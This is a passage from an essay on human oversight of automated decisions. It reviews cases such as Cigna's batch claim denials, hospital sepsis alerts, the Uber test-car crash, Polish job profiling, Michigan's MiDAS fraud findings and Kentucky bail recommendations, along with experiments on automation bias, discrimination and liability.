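At the insurer Cigna, doctors reviewed some denials in batches. Cigna has a list, called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. Software compares each claim with the list and flags those that don't match. Former employees told ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in 2023 that company doctors then signed the denials without opening the patients' files. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

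According to leaked records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or roughly five working years.

Nick van Terheyden was among the patients affected. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". After he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test.

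In a leaked document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected 17,800 more denials a year and savings of about $2.4 million, and it went on to add the test. If 5% of patients appealed, about 16,900 of those denials would stand each year without anyone looking at them again.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but the more important dispute is whether a doctor looked at the claim.

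If the leaked account is right, fear explains little here, because doctors who never opened a file would not have seen any errors to report. According to a former official who helped devise the process, some executives wondered whether it was legal, and Cigna's lawyers told them it was.

Leaked scorecards showed how many PxDx cases each doctor cleared every month. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, described a similar dashboard for cases that nurses had flagged, which were separate from PxDx. Cigna shared it with more than 70 doctors, according to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Day alleged that speed affected raises and bonuses, Managed Healthcare Executive reported, while Cigna denied using the scores to track individual doctors. A speed target can lead doctors to agree with a system even when it doesn't require agreement,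 because a doctor can approve 50 PxDx denials in ten seconds but has to open a file to dispute one.

Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that a California judge had allowed, in part, claims that Cigna competed unfairly and breached its duties to its members. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and two named plaintiffs remained. Both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) to file arguments about a class action from October 2026 to March 2027. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut.

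### Nurses and sepsis alerts

While insurers' software can deny patients care they need, hospital alerts can push nurses to give unnecessary treatment. Many hospitals use software to look for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, told The Wall Street Journal in 2023 about an alert she was sure was wrong. The software had reacted to her patient's high white blood cell count, but the patient had leukaemia, which can also cause a high count.

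Hospital rules required Beebe to follow the sepsis protocol. She could override the alert if a doctor approved, but she said she would face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. So she drew the patient's blood, even though this put him at risk of infection, and he did not have sepsis.

Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, told the Associated Press in 2025 about a more dangerous alert. The computer had flagged a new patient for sepsis, and the protocol called for a large amount of intravenous fluid immediately. Hart realised that the patient was on dialysis and might not cope with that much fluid. He raised this with his supervising nurse, who told him to follow the protocol. The patient got a slower infusion only because a doctor nearby stepped in.

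These are allegations by individual nurses, and Beebe was also a union representative. Requiring a doctor's approval for overrides is defensible, since untreated sepsis can kill within hours. But if nurses are disciplined for wrong overrides and not for obeying false alarms, they have a reason to obey even when they are nearly certain an alert is false. A nurse who overrode 20 alerts, each with a 5% chance of being right, could expect to be wrong about one of them and face discipline.

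In a 2023 survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United, about a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices about matters such as care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of these nurses, 17% could override the decision, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% were not allowed to override it. A union's survey may attract nurses with complaints, so the one-quarter figure is probably less reliable than the finding that override rules vary.

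### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and failed to predict her path. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid reacting to false alarms. They had also set the car's original automatic braking to switch off whenever their software was driving.

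The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was the last safeguard. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone until about a second before the crash. She had said in an interview that she was monitoring the car's display.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record data on the software's performance. It then removed the second person. The remaining operator had to watch for rare mistakes for hours, with nobody beside her to notice if her attention drifted. Uber had cameras inside the cars, but the NTSB found that managers rarely checked the footage.

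Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck operation, objected to these conditions in an email to executives and lawyers, which the news site The Information published that December. Miller warned that the test fleet had suffered damage nearly every other day in February and that some operators seemed poorly trained. He wanted fewer cars on the road and two people in each. Uber had little time to reorganise the fleet before the crash, so the leaked email doesn't prove that his superiors had rejected his advice. When Uber resumed road tests that December, it put two people in each car again.

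The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising operators weakly and doing too little to prevent automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Vasquez is the safety driver in Elish's account of the moral crumple zone, but she had also made a serious mistake by looking at her phone.

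### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers alleged that commanders approved wide use of its results early in the war that began in October 2023, after checking a sample and finding them about 90% accurate.

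Officers sometimes spent only around 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, and used that time to confirm that the target was male, according to a summary of the reports in the Amsterdam psychology magazine Spiegeloog. At that pace an officer could approve 180 people an hour, and if 10% of the system's results were wrong, about 18 of those approvals would be mistakes. Checking that targets were male would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian whose name or habits resembled a fighter's.

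The officers also said superiors shouted at them for more targets. They alleged that they did not have to examine the intelligence behind each result, and one called his role a "rubber stamp".

The Israeli army denied this account. It told The Guardian that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's additional restrictions.

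No court or independent investigator has tested either account. They conflict on what the software did, but their descriptions of the checks could both be true, because an army's rules can require independent checks that officers under pressure spend only 20 seconds on. Six officers' accounts can't establish how many others worked this way.

If their account is accurate, an officer who reported that one target in ten was wrong would have achieved little, because commanders already knew the error rate and had decided to accept it.

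## Records of how often staff overrule automated decisions

A log of decisions covers a whole workforce, whereas the accounts of Lavender came from six officers who worked with it. Several public bodies have kept such logs, and researchers have used them to count how often staff overrule a system, though the counts are harder to interpret than they look.

### One Polish profile in 170

The best-known figure comes from the Polish job centres whose managers sometimes discouraged or forbade changes to the program's results. Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, or about one in 170, according to a 2015 labour ministry letter cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

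The program used the answers to 24 questions. It filled in eight from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 after an interview. Each answer scored between 0 and 8 points, and a higher total meant worse prospects of finding work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, report that more than 22 points put a person in the second profile and more than 59 in the third. People in the third profile, about a third of the unemployed, lost access to nearly all training and job subsidies, and they could not appeal.

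A counsellor who wanted to change the profile had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 people, and interviews that December lasted an average of 5.2 minutes. Jedrzej Niklas reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

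Counsellors knew how to make changes, since 49.3% of them had made at least one. If each counsellor profiled 234 people, 0.58% comes to an average of between one and two changes each, so many of them probably used the option once or twice and then stopped.

Some changes may also have hurt the unemployed person. The ministry's manual allowed counsellors to change a profile when someone's attitude did not match their answers. It described the override partly as a defence against people who lied to get services, so the 0.58% does not measure how many people counsellors helped by overruling the program.

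The log also missed much of the counsellors' judgement, because they could steer the result before the program calculated it. Suppose a woman says she registered because she wants both a job and health insurance. The form accepts only one main reason, and the log doesn't count the counsellor's choice between them as an override. Help with finding work scores 0 points and health insurance scores 4. If her other answers total 56, choosing work leaves her in the second profile, while choosing health insurance brings her to 60 points and moves her to the third.

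Counsellors constantly had to make choices like this. The list of obstacles to work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" for some homeless people and a lack of job-seeking skills for others. Staff at one office said they made sure a homeless person was placed in the third profile whatever the score. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research on oversight has focused on the reviewer's cognitive limits and neglected policy, organisation, professional norms and technology, all of which affected how Polish staff checked the program.

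### What 58 overrides can mean

At the Polish rate, staff would override 58 of every 10,000 outputs. Whether that is too few depends on how many of the 10,000 are wrong. The table is based on the best possible case, in which every override corrects a real error.

| Wrong outputs in 10,000 | Errors corrected | Errors left standing | Share of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 58 | 2 | 97% |
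| 800 | 58 | 742 | 7% |
| 3,000 | 58 | 2,942 | 2% |

If all 58 overrides were correct, staff would fix nearly all of 60 errors but only about 7% of 800. Overrides can also be mistakes. If there were 800 errors and half of the overrides were wrong, staff would correct 29 errors and create 29 new ones, leaving 800 wrong decisions.

The general relationship is

o = e × c + (1 − e) × f

where o is the override rate, e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the share of wrong outputs that staff reject, and f is the share of correct outputs that they reject by mistake. An organisation that logs overrides knows o and nothing else. To judge its reviewers it needs c and f, and it can't work those out unless somebody checks a sample of cases independently, including cases where staff agreed with the system.

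The Polish figure has not been checked in this way, and it's not obvious what a correct profile would have been. There is some indirect evidence that staff did not think the program was right 99.4% of the time. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. These complaints concern the system as a whole, so they can't be turned into an error rate.

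### Michigan's fraud accusations, with and without staff

Michigan rechecked its automated fraud decisions after they had already caused harm. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced a program called MiDAS in 2013 to find benefit fraud, and until August 2015 the program could accuse and penalise people without any human decision. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press, and described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, suggest that a fault in importing data often led the program to accuse people without all the necessary information.

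Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported 53,633 fraud findings between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state first reviewed 22,427 of them and concluded that 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades, a union body. These figures are the source of the widely quoted 93% error rate, which the Associated Press (2017) described as the rate for cases the computer had decided alone.

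The agency then began reviewing roughly 28,000 cases in which staff had some involvement. In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) announced that it had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged annual ones.

So the reversal rate was about half as high where a person had taken part. This doesn't establish that staff halved the errors, because the figures include only the accusations that went ahead. They leave out any flag that an officer looked at and dropped.

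Staff may have received the same mix of flags as the computer, with 930 out of 1,000 wrong, and approved all 70 correct ones. For 47.5% of their accusations to be wrong, they would also have approved about 63 wrong flags (63 ÷ 133 ≈ 0.475), which means they stopped 867 of 930 false accusations, or 93%. But if the cases reaching staff were simpler or better documented, and only 47.5% were wrong to begin with, staff would have stopped none.

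The flattering version is hard to believe, because staff would have had to examine around 210,000 flags and drop almost seven out of eight to end up with 28,000 accusations at that rate. The truth is probably somewhere between the two, and "some level of staff involvement" could cover anything from a full investigation to a click. Either way, employees were involved in 6,872 accusations that the agency later withdrew, and that count covers only half of the staffed cases.

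By August 2017 the agency had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed a fraud penalty. It reversed about 44,000 of them and was refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports a later court settlement of $20 million, for which people had waited nearly nine years.

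### Call workers who corrected a broken score

The main evidence that reviewers can stop harmful automated decisions comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will later be taken into care or reported again. If the score for removal from home was 18 or higher, the screen marked an investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

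For a while, the tool calculated some scores wrongly because its database queries returned zeros instead of real values. The fault gave researchers a rare chance to study the effect of false scores, which would be unethical to feed to a child-abuse hotline as an experiment. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores shown on screen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

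Workers took the tool into account but did not always follow it. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the reports it would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They closed 34% of the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, even though they needed permission each time. When the fault had caused the mark, they closed 43%.

Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The investigations supported their judgment, as the social worker who visited the family opened a case in more than half of the reports scored too low, but in only 15% of the others in that range.

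The workers could see the call notes and the county's records, which still held the correct history when the tool had read a zero. They had also done the job before the tool existed and knew how to interpret those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both conditions mattered, and they ask whether workers hired later, who had always worked with the score, would do as well. Polish job-centre staff had also assessed unemployed people themselves before profiling began, but interviews of about five minutes left them little time to use that experience.

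These results support only limited conclusions. Workers still sent investigators to 57% of the families whom the tool had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation. "Wrongly" here means that the score differed from what the tool should have calculated, and even a correctly calculated score can misjudge a child's risk. Workers could also depart from a faulty score without noticing the fault, since an alarming call was reason enough to investigate.

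The call workers don't seem to have discovered the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have detected it if the tool had shown the data behind each score. Like the nurses who kept replacing missing supplies, the call workers corrected one case after another while the cause remained.

### Why a recommendation changed what Kentucky judges did

Decisions by judges in Kentucky show that even judges respond to who will get the blame. They should be the least timid reviewers, because no manager sets them a quota and they can reject a recommendation without asking anyone.

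After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge and describes the case, and the judge decides within minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. In early 2011 the officer could also pass on a risk level from a simple checklist. From March, a score of 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, while the method of calculating risk stayed the same. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

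*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Among roughly 131,000 cases, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Judges already had the risk levels before the law changed, so these results suggest that a recommendation does more than convey information.

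A second comparison was between defendants just on either side of the cut-off, who had almost the same predicted risk. After the law, a defendant who scored 13 was 12.7 percentage points more likely to get release without money bail than one who scored 14. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because judges reacted to the word "high" and because defendants just above the line more often had earlier felony convictions. The remaining 6.2 percentage points are the effect of the recommendation, an increase of about 40% on the 16% rate for defendants who scored 14.

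The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and this complicates the comparison. Albright estimated that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases, and adjusting for the remaining cases gives an increase of 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points even for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a checklist.

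Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes it cheaper for a judge to be wrong. In a simplified model, judges care only about damage to their reputation. A judge sets money bail if

P(m) × Cₘ > P(d) × C_d

Here P(m) is the chance that a released defendant misses court or is arrested again, and Cₘ is the blame the judge would receive for it. P(d) is the chance that a defendant who has to post money stays in jail, and C_d is the downside of that for the judge. Suppose P(m) is 20%, Cₘ is 5, P(d) is 50% and C_d is 1. Release has an expected downside of 1.0 and money bail 0.5, so the judge sets money bail. If the judge can point to the legislature's recommendation, Cₘ might fall to 2. The expected downside of release would then be 0.4, so the judge would release the same defendant, although the chance of misconduct hasn't changed.

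The data fit this account but do not prove it. Judges may have released more people because they felt bound to respect a new law, not because they were concerned for their reputations. They may also have wanted to avoid giving a reason, though that took only a moment. Albright's evidence on blame is anecdotal. For example, a Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) also gives the account some support, since it describes judges using risk scores to manage their own legitimacy.

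In Kentucky, the recommendation protected judges from blame for decisions that favoured the defendant. When a benefits agency's program recommends a debt, an officer who follows it gets the same kind of protection, but at the claimant's expense. That protection can fail, as it did for Uber's safety driver. A judge who follows a statute can point to the legislature, but an employer may blame an officer for a decision she made by following a supplier's software.

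### When more overrides make things worse

Kentucky's judges still often rejected the new recommendation. Adding the 15-point rise to the base of 31% suggests that slightly over half of low- and moderate-risk defendants still got money bail. The effect also seems to have faded. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by the start of 2016, and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores. Albright's data end in June 2013, too early to show this decline.

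Megan Stevenson, the economist who first studied the 2011 law, told The Intercept that Kentucky judges in a 2019 study had read "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. In an earlier version of Albright's work, presented in slides, judges likewise departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for a similar racial gap in Allegheny County and did not find one.

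A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that introducing risk assessment tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that when the tool recommended release, 15% of judges agreed less than 40% of the time and 22% agreed more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the tool's recommendations often gave more weight than it did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge.

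The judges often disagreed with the tool, but most had no extra knowledge that made their overrides useful. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. In the earlier formula, o was high for these judges mainly because f was high. An agency that tried to raise its override rate could easily get the same result.

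Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people across eight US jurisdictions, notes that the officers who administer pretrial assessments can override the scores, as judges can. A count of judges' decisions alone would leave out those changes, just as the Polish log left out the choices that counsellors made during interviews.

### Reasons for rejecting, none for accepting

In Poland, counsellors had to type a justification only when they rejected the program's result. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend the next steps in immigration cases. According to the campaign group Privacy International, officials similarly have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. In a complaint to the regulator, reported by Computer Weekly, the group called such features "design nudges" towards acceptance. Lawyers for some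 of the migrants affected say, in a statement published by Privacy International, that officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording any reasons.

The Home Office disputes the implication. It told the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, that IPIC only makes recommendations, that a member of staff considers each one, and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. That would make IPIC different from naviHealth's program, where case managers had a target for staying close to the forecast. But even without a target, staff can notice that rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it, because they have to write a reason. If a written reason takes three minutes and an official handles 60 cases a day, rejecting ten recommendations adds half an hour of work.

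Asking staff to explain their overrides helps an organisation find faults in the system, and it may discourage the kind of careless or biased override that was common among judges. But if staff explain only their overrides, the record is nearly useless for checking their decisions to accept recommendations. An auditor can read why an official rejected ten recommendations but cannot tell whether the official read the 50 that were accepted.

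Nor does every one-sided demand suppress overrides, as a comparison of three of the systems shows.

| System | What staff had to do to override | How often they did |
|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Type a justification that the ministry could inspect | 0.58% |
| Allegheny, cases marked mandatory | Get a supervisor's approval | 34% |
| Kentucky bail, low and moderate risk | Say a few words to an officer on the phone | Roughly half |

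The rates are not strictly comparable, because the share of bad recommendations may have differed as much as the rates did. Still, the Allegheny figure suggests that extra steps alone do not explain the Polish one, since asking a supervisor is about as much trouble as typing a sentence. But a supervisor answers on the spot and shares responsibility for the decision, whereas a Polish counsellor typed a reason and then waited to see whether anyone would hold it against her.

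### Loan officers who had nothing to override

Some employees cannot override automated decisions, so there are no overrides to record. *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) describes a large German bank that researchers followed from 2019 to 2025, while an AI system decided on loan applications. Loan officers could not change a decision, but they had to explain it to the customer. The system supplied a few bullet points of explanation, which often made little sense to the officers. For example, it might cite an "unstable financial situation" for someone with a steady income and no open loans.

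The officers were reluctant to admit that they didn't understand, because customers expected them to be experts. So they made up familiar reasons that they hoped customers would find plausible, such as a weak credit history or stricter income rules due to inflation, even when those had nothing to do with the system's decision. Many customers left confused because the explanation did not match their finances, and several told the researchers that they had noticed the officer's uncertainty.

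The officers in this account gave doubtful decisions an expert's endorsement to protect their standing with customers, not because they feared dismissal. This also misdirected complaints, because a customer who is told that his credit history is weak will dispute that instead of the rule that actually led to his rejection. Some customers moved to a competitor, the silent exit that Hirschman described.

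## Experiments on noticing errors, blame and the employer's wishes

The German loan officers could tell that the system's explanations made little sense, but many reviewers may never notice such problems. Override records don't show whether staff missed an error or noticed it and kept quiet, but in an experiment, researchers can plant errors and then ask people what they noticed.

### A heart-sound program that got steadily worse

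Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, gave 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students 40 recordings of heartbeats to classify as normal or abnormal. An AI program offered a verdict on each recording. The researchers told participants that the program had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited its verdicts so that nine of the first ten were correct, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different heartbeat, as an extra clue that something had broken.

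Participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. They would have done better to accept every verdict in the first block, when the program was right 90% of the time, and to ignore the program in later blocks. Half of them gave their own answer before seeing the program's, and the accuracy of those unaided answers did not fall significantly as the program got worse.

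Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice, a popular remedy for automation bias, did not help here. The remedy is meant to make people use the advice to test their own answer instead of replacing it. In the last block, participants who decided first ended up with 52% correct, about the same as chance, while those who saw the program's verdict first got 65%.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the doctors doubted themselves before they doubted the program. Their confidence in their own first answers dropped sooner than their trust in the program, although those answers were as good as before. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though the program was by then wrong every time.

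Afterwards, 6 of the 48 participants reported noticing that the program had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked specifically about changes in the system. Every verdict in the last block was wrong, so every correct answer there was an override. Participants therefore overruled the program 58% of the time in that block, yet most did not conclude that it was failing. The call workers in Allegheny County had similarly departed from faulty scores without, it seems, discovering the fault.

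The trial was small and tested one isolated task. A doctor on a ward could examine the patient and look at other results, which would make some errors easier to catch. But she would also be tired and short of time, and a real program would probably fail less dramatically than this one.

### Small errors corrected, large ones left alone

Schlicker's participants had medical training, whereas those in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) were mostly students. In this experiment, 292 people in Switzerland had to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each pupil, such as a favourite subject and the family's social status. They could choose advice from a statistical model or another person, and they knew that the two were equally accurate on average. Some participants had to submit the advice unchanged, while others could adjust it.

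Participants who couldn't change the model's advice chose to use it 66% of the time. Allowing adjustments raised that to 73%, but the adjustments slightly increased the average error, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. An organisation could therefore win acceptance for a system by promising a human check, even if the check doesn't improve the predictions.

The difference in accuracy is tiny, and how participants handled the worst advice matters more. When the advice was at least 26 points off, they adjusted it 60% of the time, compared with 64% for better advice. Their adjustments were also smaller, averaging 9.6 points compared with 11.3. Even if every adjustment had been in the right direction, the average correction to a large error would have been under 6 points (0.60 × 9.6 ≈ 5.8).

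Participants had exactly the same information as the model, which probably explains much of this. If a pupil does far better than her profile suggests, neither a person nor a program can tell that from the profile. The Allegheny workers, by contrast, had call notes that the tool did not use. Sele and Chugunova conclude that their participants failed as an "emergency brake", but without extra information they had little chance of succeeding. They also received no feedback, so they could not learn which corrections had helped. They still believed in human oversight. When asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), half chose a number above 85.

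### Recruiters, bankers and the company's interests

People might miss errors in heart sounds or test scores because the errors are hidden. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested overseers who knew about the flaw from the start. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy.

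The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes and then decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. One, which they called "fair", ignored gender and nationality. The other used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the discriminatory one. Recruiters earned money according to how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved, and bankers according to how much one of theirs had repaid. The researchers told people with the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

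Participants mostly relied on their own judgment. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. This reduced their pay. Bankers with the discriminatory AI earned 110 points on average and would have earned 120 by following it. The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

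The discriminatory AI still changed who got chosen. Without AI, participants leaned slightly towards women, but men who received the discriminatory advice leaned against women. Italian applicants were also chosen less often, and the shift was larger among Italian participants than among German ones. Even a weak influence can change many outcomes if it always favours the same group. For example, if 10,000 pairs of equally good applicants compete for 10,000 jobs, moving the odds from 50% to 55% moves 500 jobs from one group to the other.

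These overseers were willing to disagree with the AI, and the researchers had told them what was wrong with it, but they did not use their disagreement to correct the discrimination. They rated the two AIs as equally fair. The fair AI removed the lean towards women, but German participants still favoured Germans when they used it. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone "is insufficient to prevent discrimination". That conclusion is reasonable for the oversight it tested, in which nobody asked or paid the overseers to prevent discrimination.

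Afterwards the researchers interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. Interviewees generally saw it as their job to represent their employer's point of view and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," said one who worked in finance in Germany. Another thought that whether to favour a characteristic "depends on what our company policy says about it". Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it was part of the company's strategy. Interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. One said she had limited freedom to depart from a program's assessment if she had spoken to the customer and could justify her view.

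This evidence about company interests is much weaker than the rest of the study. Thirteen volunteers can't represent 1,411 professionals, and they described their jobs rather than explaining measured choices. The experiment didn't include an employer. To test the effect of a company's wishes, Gaudeul and colleagues would have had to tell some participants that the firm wanted more loans approved, or that it would check for discrimination, and compare the results.

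The interviews suggest a reason for silence that has little to do with fear. The people quoted had adopted the company's purpose as their own standard, and someone who judges a decision by that standard may not see a fault to report. They described no threats, and most of the professionals in the experiment had some standing at work, since only about 5% had nobody reporting to them.

### How jurors judge a doctor who overrules an AI

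Staff who do see a fault have to consider who will get the blame if they act on it and are wrong. Medicine has the best experiments on this, because researchers can show hundreds of potential jurors the same case and vary one detail.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher score means a lower risk of liability.

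*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. German courts rely on medical experts instead of juries, so the study included German physicians, who could serve as such experts. The table gives the average ratings.

| Who judged | Standard dose advised, doctor accepted | Standard dose advised, doctor rejected | High dose advised, doctor accepted | High dose advised, doctor rejected |
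|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

When the AI advised the standard dose, accepting its advice was safer with all four groups. When it advised the high dose, accepting was slightly safer in the 2020 study, and the later study found no meaningful difference. Overruling the AI was not clearly safer in any of the eight comparisons, even when the doctor did so to give the standard dose.

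In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had advised it and 4.55 if the AI had advised against it, a difference of 1.22. The difference was the same for the high dose (5.09 − 3.87). Giving the standard dose rather than the high one added 0.68 points, whether or not the AI agreed with the doctor's choice. The AI's agreement therefore protected the doctor nearly twice as much as following normal practice did. Among US adults in 2023, the AI's agreement added only 0.42 points and giving the standard dose only 0.29. Americans may have become less impressed by medical AI, although the later study also worded its question a little differently.

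Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published an experiment in 2025 in which 1,334 US adults judged whether a radiologist was liable for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 72.9% held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed if an AI had flagged it, compared with 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

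So the legally safer choice is to agree with an AI that raises an alarm. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 100 alarms and is right about 95 of them. If the mock jurors' verdicts on the brain bleed carried over to real trials, and all five patients with a missed bleed sued, she would lose three or four of the cases (5 × 0.729 ≈ 3.6). If the AI had also missed those five bleeds, she would lose two or three. She could avoid the risk by accepting all 100 alarms, but then 95 people without a bleed might have more tests they didn't need. The nurses who obeyed sepsis alerts they believed were false had a similar choice.

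Jurors blamed the radiologist less often once they knew how often the AI made mistakes. When the researchers disclosed that half of its alarms were false, the share who blamed the radiologist for dismissing a correct alarm about a bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, the share blaming the radiologist fell from half to a third after jurors learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong.

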